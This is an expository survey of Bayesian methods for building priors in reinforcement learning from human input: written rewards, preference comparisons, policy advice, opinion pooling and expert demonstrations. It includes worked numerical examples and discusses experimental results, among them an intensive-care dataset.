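A handful of questions is a great improvement on an eleven-hour interview, but the answers came from stored utilities, so the simulated women never grew tired or contradicted themselves. The largest loss under the looser threshold was more than a quarter of the scale, which shows the risk of relying on a population prior. Someone with unusual preferences may get bad advice because the computer stops asking too soon. An agent that uses worst-case regret would protect her if her bounds were correct, but it would usually have to ask more questions.

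### A written reward as evidence

Designers often write down a reward function instead of answering questions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this written reward as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only lawns and dirt paths in mind, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the function literally may later drive through lava.

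Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the environment they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[true reward of the robot's behaviour])

Here w* is the weights of the true reward, w̃ is the weights the designer wrote, and M̃ is the training environment. The expectation is over what a robot that follows w̃ would do in M̃, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior on w*. In one approximation, the robot behaves as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that her reward produces, so β is a pseudo-count.

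Suppose the true penalty for lava is either 0 or 10, each with a prior probability of one half. The training environment has no lava, so both values make the written reward equally likely, and the probabilities stay at one half. The posterior for anything the designer never considered is therefore the same as the prior. The robot stays out of the lava because it plans cautiously. It draws several sets of weights from its posterior and looks for a path that does well even under the worst of them.

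Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Their robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the robots had 50 raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on safe kinds of ground. The experiments involved no human designers. The cautious robot would also avoid a pot of gold if it had not seen one in training, just as it avoids lava. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind.

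This approach takes little of the person's time, since she writes a single function and answers no questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's task easier by letting her write a separate reward for each training environment. The robot then combines these rewards as independent pieces of evidence. Independence is a strong assumption, because a designer who forgets lava once will probably forget it every time. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the robot still needs a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to update it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also distinguishes written from intended rewards, and models the true reward as a random variable because it is too complex to write down exactly.

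### Choosing between two runs

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches two short runs of the agent and picks the better one. She needn't put a number on anything. The usual model of her choice, named after Bradley and Terry, is

P(she prefers run A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two runs. With β = 5, a difference of 0.2 gives a probability of 73%, and with β = 10 it gives 88%. A choice between whole runs reveals little about which moments mattered, so many different reward functions fit the same answers, and the agent usually needs a lot of comparisons to tell them apart.

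A structural prior reduces the number of comparisons needed by favouring reward functions of a certain shape. In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022), the agent learns to predict how a run will continue and gives larger rewards, positive or negative, to the states that help most with the prediction. A second model predicts which run the person will choose and shows which states influenced the choice. On an eight-by-eight grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner, this method needed 40 comparisons and the baseline needed 96.

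Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, extended the idea to simulated robots. Suppose the current reward estimate totals 10 over a four-step run, and the prediction model weights the steps 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Training then pulls the steps' rewards towards 1, 2, 6 and 1, while still fitting the person's choices. The average success rate on robot-arm tasks was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for the baseline, and some tasks needed half as many comparisons. Spreading the total evenly over the steps did about as well as the baseline, so most of the gain came from the weights. On a window-opening task, the method did better with 20% of the answers wrong than the baseline did with none wrong.

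A program generated all these answers from a known reward function, so the results don't show whether the steps that help prediction are also the ones people care about. Verma and Metcalf name this match as their main assumption and note that people may differ. Their prior is a penalty in the training objective, not a probability distribution that anyone stated. When they made the penalty so large that it outweighed the answers, the agent learned nothing.

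*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent a Gaussian prior on the reward weights and a Dirichlet prior on the dynamics. The agent first updates both with a stored set of comparisons. It then picks two policies by Thompson sampling and runs them, and the rater chooses the better run. The agent updates on that choice and repeats the process. The goal is a good final policy, so poor runs during learning are acceptable.

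An analyst could set this Gaussian prior from an interview. If the owner is 90% sure that a free Saturday is worth between 0.5 and 0.9, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.12. Agnihotri and colleagues began with what they call an uninformed prior and relied on stored comparisons, so they didn't test a prior set by interview. In two small benchmarks, swimming up a river and driving a weak car up a hill, their agent had lower regret than two earlier methods, although one of those received none of the stored data. Regret fell further with more comparisons or better raters. They also tried the method on over 500,000 human choices between generated images, where it reached higher final rewards than one of the earlier methods on the example prompts. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) includes a simpler version for bandits.

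In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent finds the reward weights that best fit the comparisons, then samples from a Gaussian around them. This resembles Thompson sampling, but the Gaussian isn't a prior, because it doesn't incorporate anyone's earlier beliefs.

### When the answer depends on the question

All these methods assume that the person has stable values and that her answers reveal them. The prenatal interviews cast doubt on this. The women rated each outcome twice, once with a standard gamble and once on a visual scale. The two are known to produce very different numbers, so Chajewska and Koller treated the results as two separate databases. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that the order of the probabilities in a standard gamble also affects the result. People who have lived through an outcome also tend to give it a higher utility than people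 who only imagine it.

The damage depends on the size of the shift. Suppose the wording can move the owner's answer about Saturdays by 0.1 in either direction. A "yes" at 0.5 then shows only that r₁ is at least 0.4, so the worst-case regret falls from 6 to 2, rather than to the 1 it would reach if wording had no effect. A "no" shows only that r₁ is below 0.6, so the regret falls to 3 rather than 2. Both are still much better than 6. If the wording can move her answer by 0.3, the regret falls only to 4 or 5, and the question helps little. An agent that ignores the shift is worse off, because a mistaken answer makes it discard the true value and trust a false guarantee. If r₁ is 0.2 and r₂ is 1, for example, a mistaken "yes" leads the agent to calculate a worst-case regret of 1 when the actual regret is 4.

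Easy questions give some protection, because people answer most reliably when the threshold is far from the point where they have no preference. In the prenatal simulations, the average distance from that point was 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second and 0.13 for the third. A shift of 0.1 would therefore change few answers to the first question but could change many to the third.

Asking a rater more questions reduces only some errors. Agnihotri and colleagues describe a rater with two numbers: β, which determines how consistently she chooses, and λ, which determines how close her idea of the reward is to the true one. Her idea differs from the truth by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ, which stays the same for every question. With enough comparisons, the agent can work out exactly what she thinks, but her answers together are worth no more than one measurement of the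 true reward with that error. If λ is 10, an agent with no other information can never reduce the standard deviation of its estimate below 0.1. The main benchmark comparison used a λ of 50, or an error of 0.02, which is optimistic if the wording of a question matters. The model also assumes that errors average out to zero across raters. This fails if the wording biases everyone in the same direction, and adding raters won't correct it.

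A better check is to ask in two ways and see whether the policy changes. The analyst could ask the owner what she would pay for a free Saturday, and then what a customer would have to pay her to give one up. If she says 0.65 and 0.9, policy 1 is best either way, so the discrepancy doesn't matter. If she says 0.3 and 0.9, policy 2 is best under the first answer and policy 1 under the second, and no observation of the machine can show which answer is right. The objection is then correct, because the wording of the question determines which policy is chosen. The analyst can still describe both policies to her, with their ten Saturdays and six rush orders, and ask which she would rather have.

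## Policies: combining beliefs about what to do with beliefs about the world

People who struggle to put a number on a probability or a free Saturday can often still say what they would do. This advice also takes fewer numbers to record. For the six-condition machine with four actions, counts for the preferred action in each condition fill a table of 24 numbers, while the pseudo-counts for the dynamics fill a table of 144. In *Towards Global Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart and Pavlov propose merging a prior over transition models with a prior over policies before learning starts. Pavlov's 2008 master's thesis of the same title gives the details. In this method, the expert states the policy knowledge in advance, and it changes what the agent believes. Other methods get policy knowledge from watching experts act, or use it only when the agent chooses an action.

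Poupart and Pavlov assume that the rewards are known, which creates a problem for the second prior. The rewards and the dynamics together determine the best policy, so a belief about the dynamics already implies a belief about policies. For example, the mechanic's Beta(7, 3) prior gives a 91% chance that more than half of all repairs succeed, and trying a repair first is the better policy exactly when they do. If the analyst then asks how sure she is that trying a repair first is better, she might say 60%. She may be sincere both times, but no single belief about repairs can produce both answers. Pavlov expects such cases, and mentions an expert who recommends one action while believing in dynamics under which another yields more reward.

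### What a policy prior means

Suppose the mechanic puts 80% on "try a repair first". This could be her probability that the policy is the best one. *Compositional Policy Priors* (Wingate, Diuk and colleagues, 2013) uses "policy prior" in this sense, and Pavlov defines the entry for an action as the probability that it is optimal in a given state. On this reading, her 80% means that the success rate exceeds one half with probability 0.8.

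It could also describe her habits: she tries a repair at eight breakdowns in ten and orders a new machine at the other two. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) models an expert in this way, with a Dirichlet prior over how often the expert takes each action. It assumes that this prior is independent of the prior over the world, so the agent learns about the world only from the outcomes of the expert's actions, not from the actions themselves. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) instead assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(c × its value), where c measures how consistently they pick the better action. Under that assumption, 80% means that she values repairing above replacing by (ln 4)/c, or about 1.4/c. An analyst who doesn't know c learns only which action she considers better.

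How often someone chooses an action can differ widely from the probability that the action is optimal. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have a mean success rate of 70%, at which a repair attempt saves €120 on average, so any formula that uses only average values gives the same result for both. But the probability that repairing first is the best policy is 91% under Beta(7, 3) and over 99.99% under Beta(70, 30). *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) makes this objection to a popular family of algorithms that turn expected rewards into a "probability of optimality", which generally has no close relationship to the agent's actual probability that an action is optimal.

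Ties cause a further difficulty. Suppose the mechanic is 60% sure that replacing the machine beats repairing it, and two dealers sell the same machine at the same price. Buying from either dealer is then optimal with probability 0.6 and repairing with probability 0.4, which sums to 1.6. The analyst could get a proper distribution by splitting the 60% evenly between the dealers, but repairing, at 40%, would then be the most probable single policy, even though the mechanic thinks it is probably wrong. Poupart and Pavlov admit in a footnote that reading their prior as a belief about optimality is flawed when several policies are optimal. They consider this harmless because their method does not distinguish between priors that differ only in how they divide probability among optimal policies. The division could still mislead an agent that simply followed the most probable policy.

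Asking about one state at a time also loses information. Suppose an expert thinks the best plan is either "left everywhere" or "right everywhere", with equal probability. In each state, she gives left and right 50% each. If an agent draws its action separately in each of ten states, it follows one of her two plans with probability 1/512. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) shows that an agent that follows the state-by-state probabilities can need time exponential in the length of the problem to reach an uncertain reward, and that an agent whose actions are consistent with each other avoids this. A mixture of Dirichlet distributions, which Poupart and Pavlov use, can represent the expert's belief by giving each plan its own component.

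To elicit beliefs about dynamics, Pavlov proposes asking the expert how likely each next state is after a given action, and how certain she is of those figures, expressed as the number of trials her belief should count for (a pseudo-count). A mechanic, for example, can base this number on the successful repairs he has counted. Pavlov suggests the same technique for policies, but a policy pseudo-count is harder to interpret because nobody observes that an action was optimal. A policy pseudo-count of 50 can only reflect how strongly the expert is convinced, which people tend to overrate.

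### Scoring a policy against a model

Poupart and Pavlov link the two priors with knowledge that no expert has to supply. Bellman's equation defines the value of following policy π from state s:

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ × Σ T(s, π(s), s′) × V^π(s′)

Here R is the immediate reward, T the probability of moving to s′, and γ the discount factor. From now on, θ stands for a complete table of transition probabilities, not just one success rate. The loss of a policy under a model is the most value it gives up in any state, compared with the best policy for that model:

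L(θ, π) = max over s of [ V*(θ, s) − V^π(θ, s) ]

The loss is zero if the policy is optimal. Pavlov notes that the maximum can too heavily penalize a policy that does badly only in a state the agent rarely reaches, and that averaging over states would correct this.

Their test world has a poor state and a good state, and every action in the good state earns 10 points. According to the agent's average estimates, action 1 moves it from the poor state to the good one with probability 0.3, and action 2 does so with probability 0.5. Once in the good state, it stays there with probability 0.8 if it takes action 1 and 0.5 if it takes action 2. The best policy is therefore action 2 in the poor state and action 1 in the good state. If the poor state earns nothing and γ is 0.99, this policy is worth 704 points from the poor state, and always taking action 1 is worth 588. Always taking action 1 therefore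 has a loss of 116, its shortfall from the poor state, because its shortfall from the good state is slightly smaller.

### A joint belief over models and policies

In Poupart and Pavlov's first construction, the agent holds one distribution over pairs of a model and a policy:

B(θ, π) = Σ cᵢⱼ × βᵢ(θ) × βⱼ(π)

Each βᵢ is a Dirichlet component over models, each βⱼ is one over policies, and the weight cᵢⱼ states how strongly the two belong together. The belief should satisfy three constraints:

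- Summing over all policies gives back the expert's prior over models.
- Summing over all models gives back her prior over policies.
- Under any given model, a policy with a greater loss never gets more belief than one with a smaller loss.

There are infinitely many models and policies, so the computer checks these constraints only at a random sample of each. It fits the components one at a time, each to what the earlier ones left unexplained, and then finds the weights by linear programming. Contradictory answers can make the constraints impossible to satisfy, so the program allows an error of ε in each constraint and minimizes ε.

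A small version for the workshop shows how data update such a belief. Suppose the belief pairs Beta(7, 3) with a policy component that repairs 90% of the time, at a weight of 0.7, and Beta(3, 7) with one that replaces 90% of the time, at a weight of 0.3. To act, the agent draws a policy from the mixture, so it repairs with probability 0.66. Three failed repairs then raise the second pair's weight to 0.78, and the probability of repairing falls to 0.27. The counts inside the policy components never change because no observation bears on them directly, so data affect the policy only by shifting weight between the pairs.

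This also explains why the agent can settle on a suboptimal policy. If repairs never work, the second pair's weight approaches one, but the agent keeps attempting repairs at one in ten breakdowns forever. If no component favours the best policy, the agent does even worse. Pavlov writes that guaranteeing optimal behaviour would require infinitely many policy components and infinite pseudo-counts in the right one.

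### A belief over models alone

The second construction stores only a belief about models, B(θ), and computes the rest from the loss:

P(π | θ) = exp(−L(θ, π)/t) / Σ exp(−L(θ, π′)/t)

This is a Boltzmann distribution, in which the temperature t controls how strongly a loss counts against a policy. Poupart and Pavlov write the formula with the loss multiplied by t, but Pavlov also says that lower temperatures give more peaked distributions, which is true only if the loss is divided by t. The table shows the formula applied to the four policies of the test world that always take the same action in the same state.

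| Action in poor state | Action in good state | Loss | Probability at t = 500 | Probability at t = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 34% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 116 | 27% | 9% |
| 2 | 2 | 213 | 22% | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 336 | 17% | 0.1% |

If P(π | θ) were the probability that π is optimal under θ, the first policy would get 100% and the others nothing. The temperature, which no expert supplied, gives the others some probability. Pavlov reports good results with temperatures around 500. No loss in this world can exceed 1,000 points, so at a temperature of 500 the best of these four policies can't get more than 71% under any model. No belief about models could then reproduce the opinion of an expert who is 90% sure that one of these policies is optimal.

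The units of the rewards matter for the same reason. *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior* (Syed, 2012) uses a similar link to predict a mentor's behaviour, treating a policy's value in a rough MDP as the logarithm of its prior probability. If one policy is worth €120 more than another, the prior odds in its favour are e¹²⁰ to 1 when values are in euros, but 1.13 to 1 when they are in thousands of euros. An analyst who uses such a link should show the expert the resulting probabilities before accepting the scale.

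With the link in place, the construction has four steps:

1. Draw models and policies at random, and compute the loss of every pair.
2. Find weights for the models under which the link reproduces the expert's prior over policies as closely as possible.
3. Fit a mixture of Dirichlet distributions both to these weights and to her prior over models.
4. Give the mixture to any existing Bayesian learning algorithm as its prior.

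Poupart and Pavlov use BEETLE, the planning algorithm that Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues published in 2006. Once the advice has been converted into a change in the agent's beliefs about the dynamics, the agent learns by ordinary counting. It can therefore recover from wrong advice if the mixture gives the true model some probability and the algorithm keeps exploring, though it learns more slowly than it would have without advice.

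### What the experiments measured

Poupart and Pavlov tested whether the policy prior helps by drawing 1,000 models from the belief and measuring their distance from the true model. Over 50 runs, the average distance was 0.5645 with the policy prior, 21% lower than the 0.7155 without it. The advice in this test was correct and very strong, with a pseudo-count of 50 for the best action in each state and 1 for the other. The result shows that good advice about actions can improve the beliefs about dynamics, but the test didn't examine the effect of wrong advice.

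Pavlov also proposed measuring inconsistency as the largest gap, across models, between a model's probability under the expert's prior and the probability implied by her advice. He kept the prior fixed and varied the advice. The third column gives the probability that each piece of advice is optimal according to that prior.

| Advice (poor state, good state) | Pavlov's label | Chance of being optimal under the prior over models | Inconsistency |
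|---|---|---|---|
| Action 2, action 1 | Consistent | 56% | 3.66 |
| Action 1, action 1 | Less consistent | 24% | 4.04 |
| Action 1, action 2 | Inconsistent | 6% | 5.25 |

The measure ranks the three correctly, but even correct advice scores 3.66, so an analyst can't tell from a single score whether an expert has contradicted herself. The percentages in the third column are easier to interpret. In a problem this small, the analyst can compute them directly and read them back to the expert.

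A third test compared rewards over 100 steps. The agent with a belief over models alone earned as much per step as the optimal policy from about the fifteenth step on, but the agent with the joint belief never did. In the thesis, both agents received the "less consistent" advice, which is wrong in the poor state. The first agent overcame the wrong advice, but it probably contributed to the second agent's failure, since policy components fitted to it would favour the wrong action. No agent learned without advice, so the test can't show how much reward the agents lost because of the wrong advice.

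Wingate, Goodman and colleagues offer better evidence on that point in *Bayesian Policy Search with Policy Priors*. Their prior determines which policies a random search tends to try. Molhoek (2024), in *Reasoning about MDPs Abstractly*, describes their experiment in a maze whose exit lies to the north. A bias towards north sped up the search, a bias towards south slowed it down, and a search that learned its own bias eventually did about as well as the one biased north. The effect of a bias can be large, because a search that picks north with probability 0.4 instead of 0.25 is about 110 times as likely to propose ten northward moves in a row, and one that picks north with probability 0.2 is about one-ninth as likely. Because this method scores every policy by its actual value, bad advice only delays the search, whereas in Poupart and Pavlov's framework it also distorts what the agent believes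 about the world.

Computing the loss for every pair of a model and a policy is the main obstacle to larger problems. With 300 of each, that means 90,000 policy evaluations. Poupart and Pavlov estimate that the time grows with the square of the number of samples and the square of the number of states. They tested the construction on software that prompts a person through the steps of a task, with 36 to 8,192 states and 18 to 128 unknown probabilities. By their estimate, the largest version should take about 50,000 times as long as the smallest with the same number of samples. Accuracy fell as the problems grew, and using more than 300 samples brought no significant improvement. They did not measure how well the software would help people. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Priors for Reinforcement Learning*, by Doshi-Velez, Wingate and colleagues, also combines knowledge of models and policies,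 but it takes the policy knowledge from demonstrations and favours models that are simple and have simple best policies.

### Reconciling two answers

An expert might assign probability 0.3 to the only model in which "left" is the best action, but also say that left is best with probability 0.8. Both probabilities are for the same event, so the analyst needs a single number. The table compares three ways to get one and shows what each would give if the expert had answered 0.8 both times.

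| Method | Answers of 0.3 and 0.8 | Answers of 0.8 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (equal linear pool) | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Equal logarithmic pool | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Multiplication as independent evidence | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The logarithmic pool takes the square roots of 0.3 × 0.8 and 0.7 × 0.2, then rescales the results to sum to one. Multiplication leaves out the square roots, which makes little difference when the answers conflict but a great deal when they agree. If the expert bases both answers on the same ten years of experience, multiplying counts those years twice, and the resulting 0.94 is overconfident before the agent has seen any data. If one answer came from her own trials and the other from a colleague's, 0.94 could be right and the logarithmic pool would be too cautious. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, draw the same distinction for groups of people.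 They recommend logarithmic pooling, which they call geometric, for opinions based on shared information and multiplication for opinions based on private information. They argue that linear pooling can be justified as a procedure but not as a way of getting closer to the truth.

The result of multiplying also depends on the probability the expert would have given left without any evidence. It is 0.63 only if that starting probability was one half. If there are four equally plausible models and left is best in only one of them, the starting probability is 0.25, so even her answer of 0.3 is slight evidence for left, and combining the answers gives 0.84. An analyst who doesn't know the starting probability should not multiply.

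Poupart and Pavlov's construction contains a compromise of this kind. The first component of their mixture is the least-squares fit to the logarithms of two sets of probabilities, one from the expert's prior over models and one from her advice. This is equivalent to fitting the average of the logarithms, which is also the average used in equal logarithmic pooling. The later step, which minimises the largest error, moves the result towards the plain average of the probabilities instead.

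Statisticians had already worked out a more general treatment. Poole and Raftery (2000), in *Inference for deterministic simulation models*, proposed Bayesian melding for simulations whose users have opinions about both the inputs and the outputs. De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2015), in *Combining probability distributions*, explain the method. If a simulation M turns inputs θ into outputs φ = M(θ), the prior on the inputs implies a prior q₁*(φ) on the outputs. The expert has also stated a prior q₂(φ) on the outputs directly. Melding pools the two:

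q̃(φ) ∝ q₁*(φ)^α × q₂(φ)^(1−α)

It then carries the result back to the inputs. For an MDP with known rewards, M is the program that computes the best policy for a model. Many models share a best policy, so a policy doesn't determine a model. The formula in *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016), a later generalisation, handles this by rescaling the original prior:

q̃(θ) = q₁(θ) × q̃(M(θ)) / q₁*(M(θ))

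The probability of every model in which left is best changes by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. *Chained Markov melding using divide and conquer sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) improves the computation of melding for chains of linked models.

For the mechanic, melding with α = 1/2 pools the 91% that her Beta(7, 3) prior implies for "try a repair first" with the 60% she stated, giving 80%. The formula therefore multiplies the prior density by 0.87 wherever the success rate is above one half and by 2.27 wherever it is below. The average success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.67, so her advice has changed the agent's expectations about repairs. The melded density also drops by a factor of 2.6 at exactly one half, which implies that a rate of 49% is far more plausible than one of 51%, and she surely doesn't believe that. A Boltzmann link would smooth out this step but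 require choosing a temperature.

The weight α is also a judgement. De Carvalho and colleagues report that Poole and Raftery chose one half because the same expert had assessed both distributions, though from different bodies of evidence. In the example with left, a weight above 0.62 on the answer about models would bring the result below one half, so left would no longer be the better choice. De Carvalho and colleagues put a prior on the weights and update it with data. They show that this can work, but the weights are hard to identify for some combinations of priors and data.

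A contradiction may contain information about rewards, but all these methods average it out as noise. A repair attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the €600 it might save. At a cost of €300, the mechanic's two answers conflict. If the cost is about €405, her Beta(7, 3) prior gives a 60% chance that trying a repair first is better, and both answers are correct. She may know of an expense that the analyst left out, such as overtime. Melding would then lower the agent's correct estimate of how often repairs succeed and leave the wrong cost in place. Before pooling the two answers, the analyst should ask her why she is only 60% sure.

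## Demonstrations: inferring an expert's beliefs from actions

Many experts act well but can't state what they believe, and others have left only a record of their work. Suppose a workshop's log shows that the mechanic responded to each of twenty breakdowns by ordering a new machine without attempting a repair. The log contains no repair outcomes, so an agent that only counts successes and failures learns nothing about θ, the probability that a repair succeeds. But if the mechanic knew the machine and wanted to keep costs down, θ must be below one half. An agent with a flat prior can therefore lower its mean estimate of θ from 0.50 to 0.25.

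This inference requires assumptions about what the mechanic knew, what she wanted and how reliably she acted on both. The methods below differ mainly in which of these they assume.

### Near-optimal treatment as a constraint

Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, apply this reasoning to whole MDPs. They know the rewards and have records of states, actions and next states, but don't know the transition dynamics. They assume that the expert only uses actions whose value is within ε of the best, and that every action the expert avoids is at least ε worse than every action the expert uses. They argue that this suits medicine because clinicians often consider several treatments about equally good without ranking them.

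Let Q(s, a; T) be the expected long-run reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, if T is the true table of transition probabilities. The method accepts a table T only if it meets two conditions in every state that appears in the records:

- Q(s, a; T) − Q(s, b; T) ≥ ε, if the expert used action a in that state and never used b.
- |Q(s, a; T) − Q(s, c; T)| ≤ ε, if the expert used both a and c.

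For example, suppose that recovery is worth 100 points, ε is 5, and doctors gave fluids to ten patients, six of whom recovered. They never gave vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. With flat priors, the average recovery rate estimated from these counts alone is 0.58 for fluids and 0.50 for vasopressors. The first condition requires the rate for vasopressors to be at least 0.05 below the rate for fluids, which lowers the average for vasopressors to 0.28. The average for fluids rises to 0.62, because a higher rate for fluids allows more possible rates for vasopressors. If doctors had used both treatments, the second condition would have kept the two rates within 0.05 of each other.

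In a problem with many steps, the value of an action depends on the whole table, so the computer has to search for one that fits:

1. List the actions the expert used in each state. In the hospital data, an action counts if doctors chose it at least 5% of the time in that state.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting.
3. Find the table closest to these estimates that meets both conditions, while holding the values of later states fixed. This makes the conditions linear, so a standard optimiser can solve the problem.
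4. Recompute the best policy and the values, add the conditions that follow from them, and repeat until the table passes in every recorded state.

The result is a single estimate. The Bayesian version draws many tables from the Dirichlet posterior and keeps only those that meet the conditions. It resembles Sunmola's truncated Dirichlet prior, except that the limits come from behaviour instead of statements. Nearly all tables drawn at random would fail the conditions, so the sampler starts at the single estimate, moves through the space of tables, and bounces back when it hits a limit. This reduces the share of discarded draws to between 20% and 60%.

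The method treats any action missing from the records as a bad one, which is risky when there are few records. If doctors choose evenly between two equally good treatments, there is a one-in-four chance that three records of that state will all contain the same treatment, and the method will then rule out the other. The simulated tests largely avoid this problem because, according to the paper's appendix, the data for each recorded state included every near-optimal action five or ten times.

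### Intensive care and two simulated worlds

The hospital records come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care patients in Boston. Benac and colleagues selected adults aged 18 to 80 whose mean arterial pressure had dropped to 65 mmHg or below. They sorted readings of oxygen, blood pressure, consciousness and kidney function into two or three levels each, which gives 36 states. The four actions are no treatment, fluids, a vasopressor, or both. A full transition table has 5,040 free probabilities, far more than any doctor could state. The reward starts at 60 and falls by 10 for each level a reading worsens, and ε is 5.

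The simulated worlds were a 25-state grid and ten random 15-state MDPs. The table shows the share of states in which the learned policy picked a near-optimal action. "New reward" means the researchers kept the dynamics but changed the goal after learning. Maximum causal entropy is an earlier method that assumes experts choose better actions exponentially more often.

| Method | Grid | Grid, new reward | Random worlds | Random worlds, new reward | Intensive care |
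|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, single estimate | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Counting, posterior | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Constraints, single estimate | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Constraints, posterior | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in intensive care result largely from the design. Nobody knows the true dynamics of these patients, so "near-optimal" there means what doctors usually did, and the constraints force the learned policy to match that. The scores don't show that patients would do better under that policy.

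The simulated worlds are a better test because their true dynamics are known. With the original reward, the constraints clearly improved decisions, but the estimated dynamics were only 0.4% to 8% closer to the truth than those from counting. This may explain why the Bayesian version did worse than plain counting (0.38 against 0.46) in the random worlds, where the new reward reversed the ranking of the states. An expert's choices reveal which actions serve the expert's own goal, and that information can be of little use for the opposite goal.

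The posterior can give some warning of such failures. Benac and colleagues take pairs of sampled tables and compute how much value the best policy for one loses if the other is true. When this disagreement was small, the learned policy tended to do well, so an analyst could check the disagreement before giving the agent a new goal. But the Bayesian version took about four hours to run on the grid, compared with a third of a second for the single estimate.

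All of this requires knowing the rewards. An extension learns the rewards and dynamics together and did almost as well on the grid, earning 115.4 points against 115.7. But its starting guess for the rewards already put 10 points at the goal and none elsewhere, which is correct except that it leaves out the penalties along the way.

### Weighing models instead of excluding them

A softer approach keeps every model and makes some less probable. Doshi-Velez and colleagues weight each world model M by how well it explains both what happened and what the expert did:

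p(M | data) ∝ p(M) × p(outcomes | M) × p(expert's actions | best policy for M)

The finch managers updated their weights with the first two factors. The third factor adds evidence from the expert's choices. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3, and the mechanic picks the better option 90% of the time. The log contains one attempted repair, which failed. The failure alone lowers the probability that θ = 0.7 from 0.50 to 0.30. But the mechanic is nine times as likely to attempt the repair if θ = 0.7, so including that choice raises the probability to 0.79.

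Suppose she then tries twice more and fails both times. If her errors are independent slips, each attempt is new evidence that she considers repairs worthwhile, and the probability of the 0.7 model rises to 0.98. If her errors come from a mistaken belief, she would make the same mistake every time, so her three choices count as one piece of evidence and the probability is 0.41. What the agent concludes from the same log therefore depends on why the analyst assumes experts err.

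Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare three ways to do the calculation when the agent sees only part of the state. The simplest samples models based on the outcomes, computes each model's best policy, and weights the model by the probability that this policy would produce the expert's actions. The second adds a prior that favours simple policies and allows the expert to be only nearly optimal. The third alternates between sampling a policy given a model and a model given a policy, which wastes fewer samples.

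The third method had the highest final reward on nine of ten standard test problems, which had from 2 to 16,321 states. Some advantage would be expected, since the two comparison methods received no expert data. Expert data may have reduced performance in one task, tracking a beach ball, although the paper concludes that it never did. The first two methods finished that task with averages of 0.11 and 0.14, while a similar learner without expert data averaged 0.20.

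### Inferring rewards when the dynamics are known

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning reverses what is known and what is unknown: the agent knows the dynamics and infers the rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, generalise an earlier version by Ramachandran and Amir. Their joint prior has two parts:

p(r, π) = p(r) × p(π | r)

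The first part is a prior over reward functions r. The second is a model of how a person with those rewards would behave. As in the previous section, better actions are exponentially more likely. Here η measures the person's consistency, and since it is also unknown, it has its own prior. The computer repeatedly proposes a reward function and a value of η, works out the resulting policy, and tends to keep proposals that make the observed actions more probable.

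Estimating η lets the agent improve on the person it watches. If someone usually turns left and occasionally turns right, an imitator copies both, but this method can treat the right turns as mistakes and always turn left. In simulations on random MDPs and mazes, the resulting policy consistently outperformed the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards. However, the simulated demonstrators made the kind of random error that the model assumes, so the tests did not cover people who are consistently wrong.

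More data won't necessarily identify the rewards either. Lazzati and Metelli (2026), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that many reward functions, which together they call the feasible set, explain the same behaviour. There are even more explanations when the dynamics are also unknown.

### Why a doctor withholds a drug

Suppose a doctor never prescribes a certain drug. Half of her patients recover without it, and recovery is worth 100 points. She would prescribe the drug only if she expected the improvement in recovery to outweigh the side effects. Three explanations fit her behaviour equally well (the numbers are invented).

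| Explanation | Recovery rate with the drug, as she believes | True rate | Cost of side effects to her | Net benefit as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug doesn't work | 50% | 50% | 10 | −10 |
| She dislikes the side effects | 70% | 70% | 30 | −10 |
| She is mistaken | 50% | 70% | 10 | −10 |

The last column is the same in each row, so even a doctor who occasionally makes mistakes would prescribe the drug equally often under all three explanations. Any record of this choice is therefore equally likely under each one, and Bayes' rule leaves the probability of each explanation unchanged, however many patients the agent has seen.

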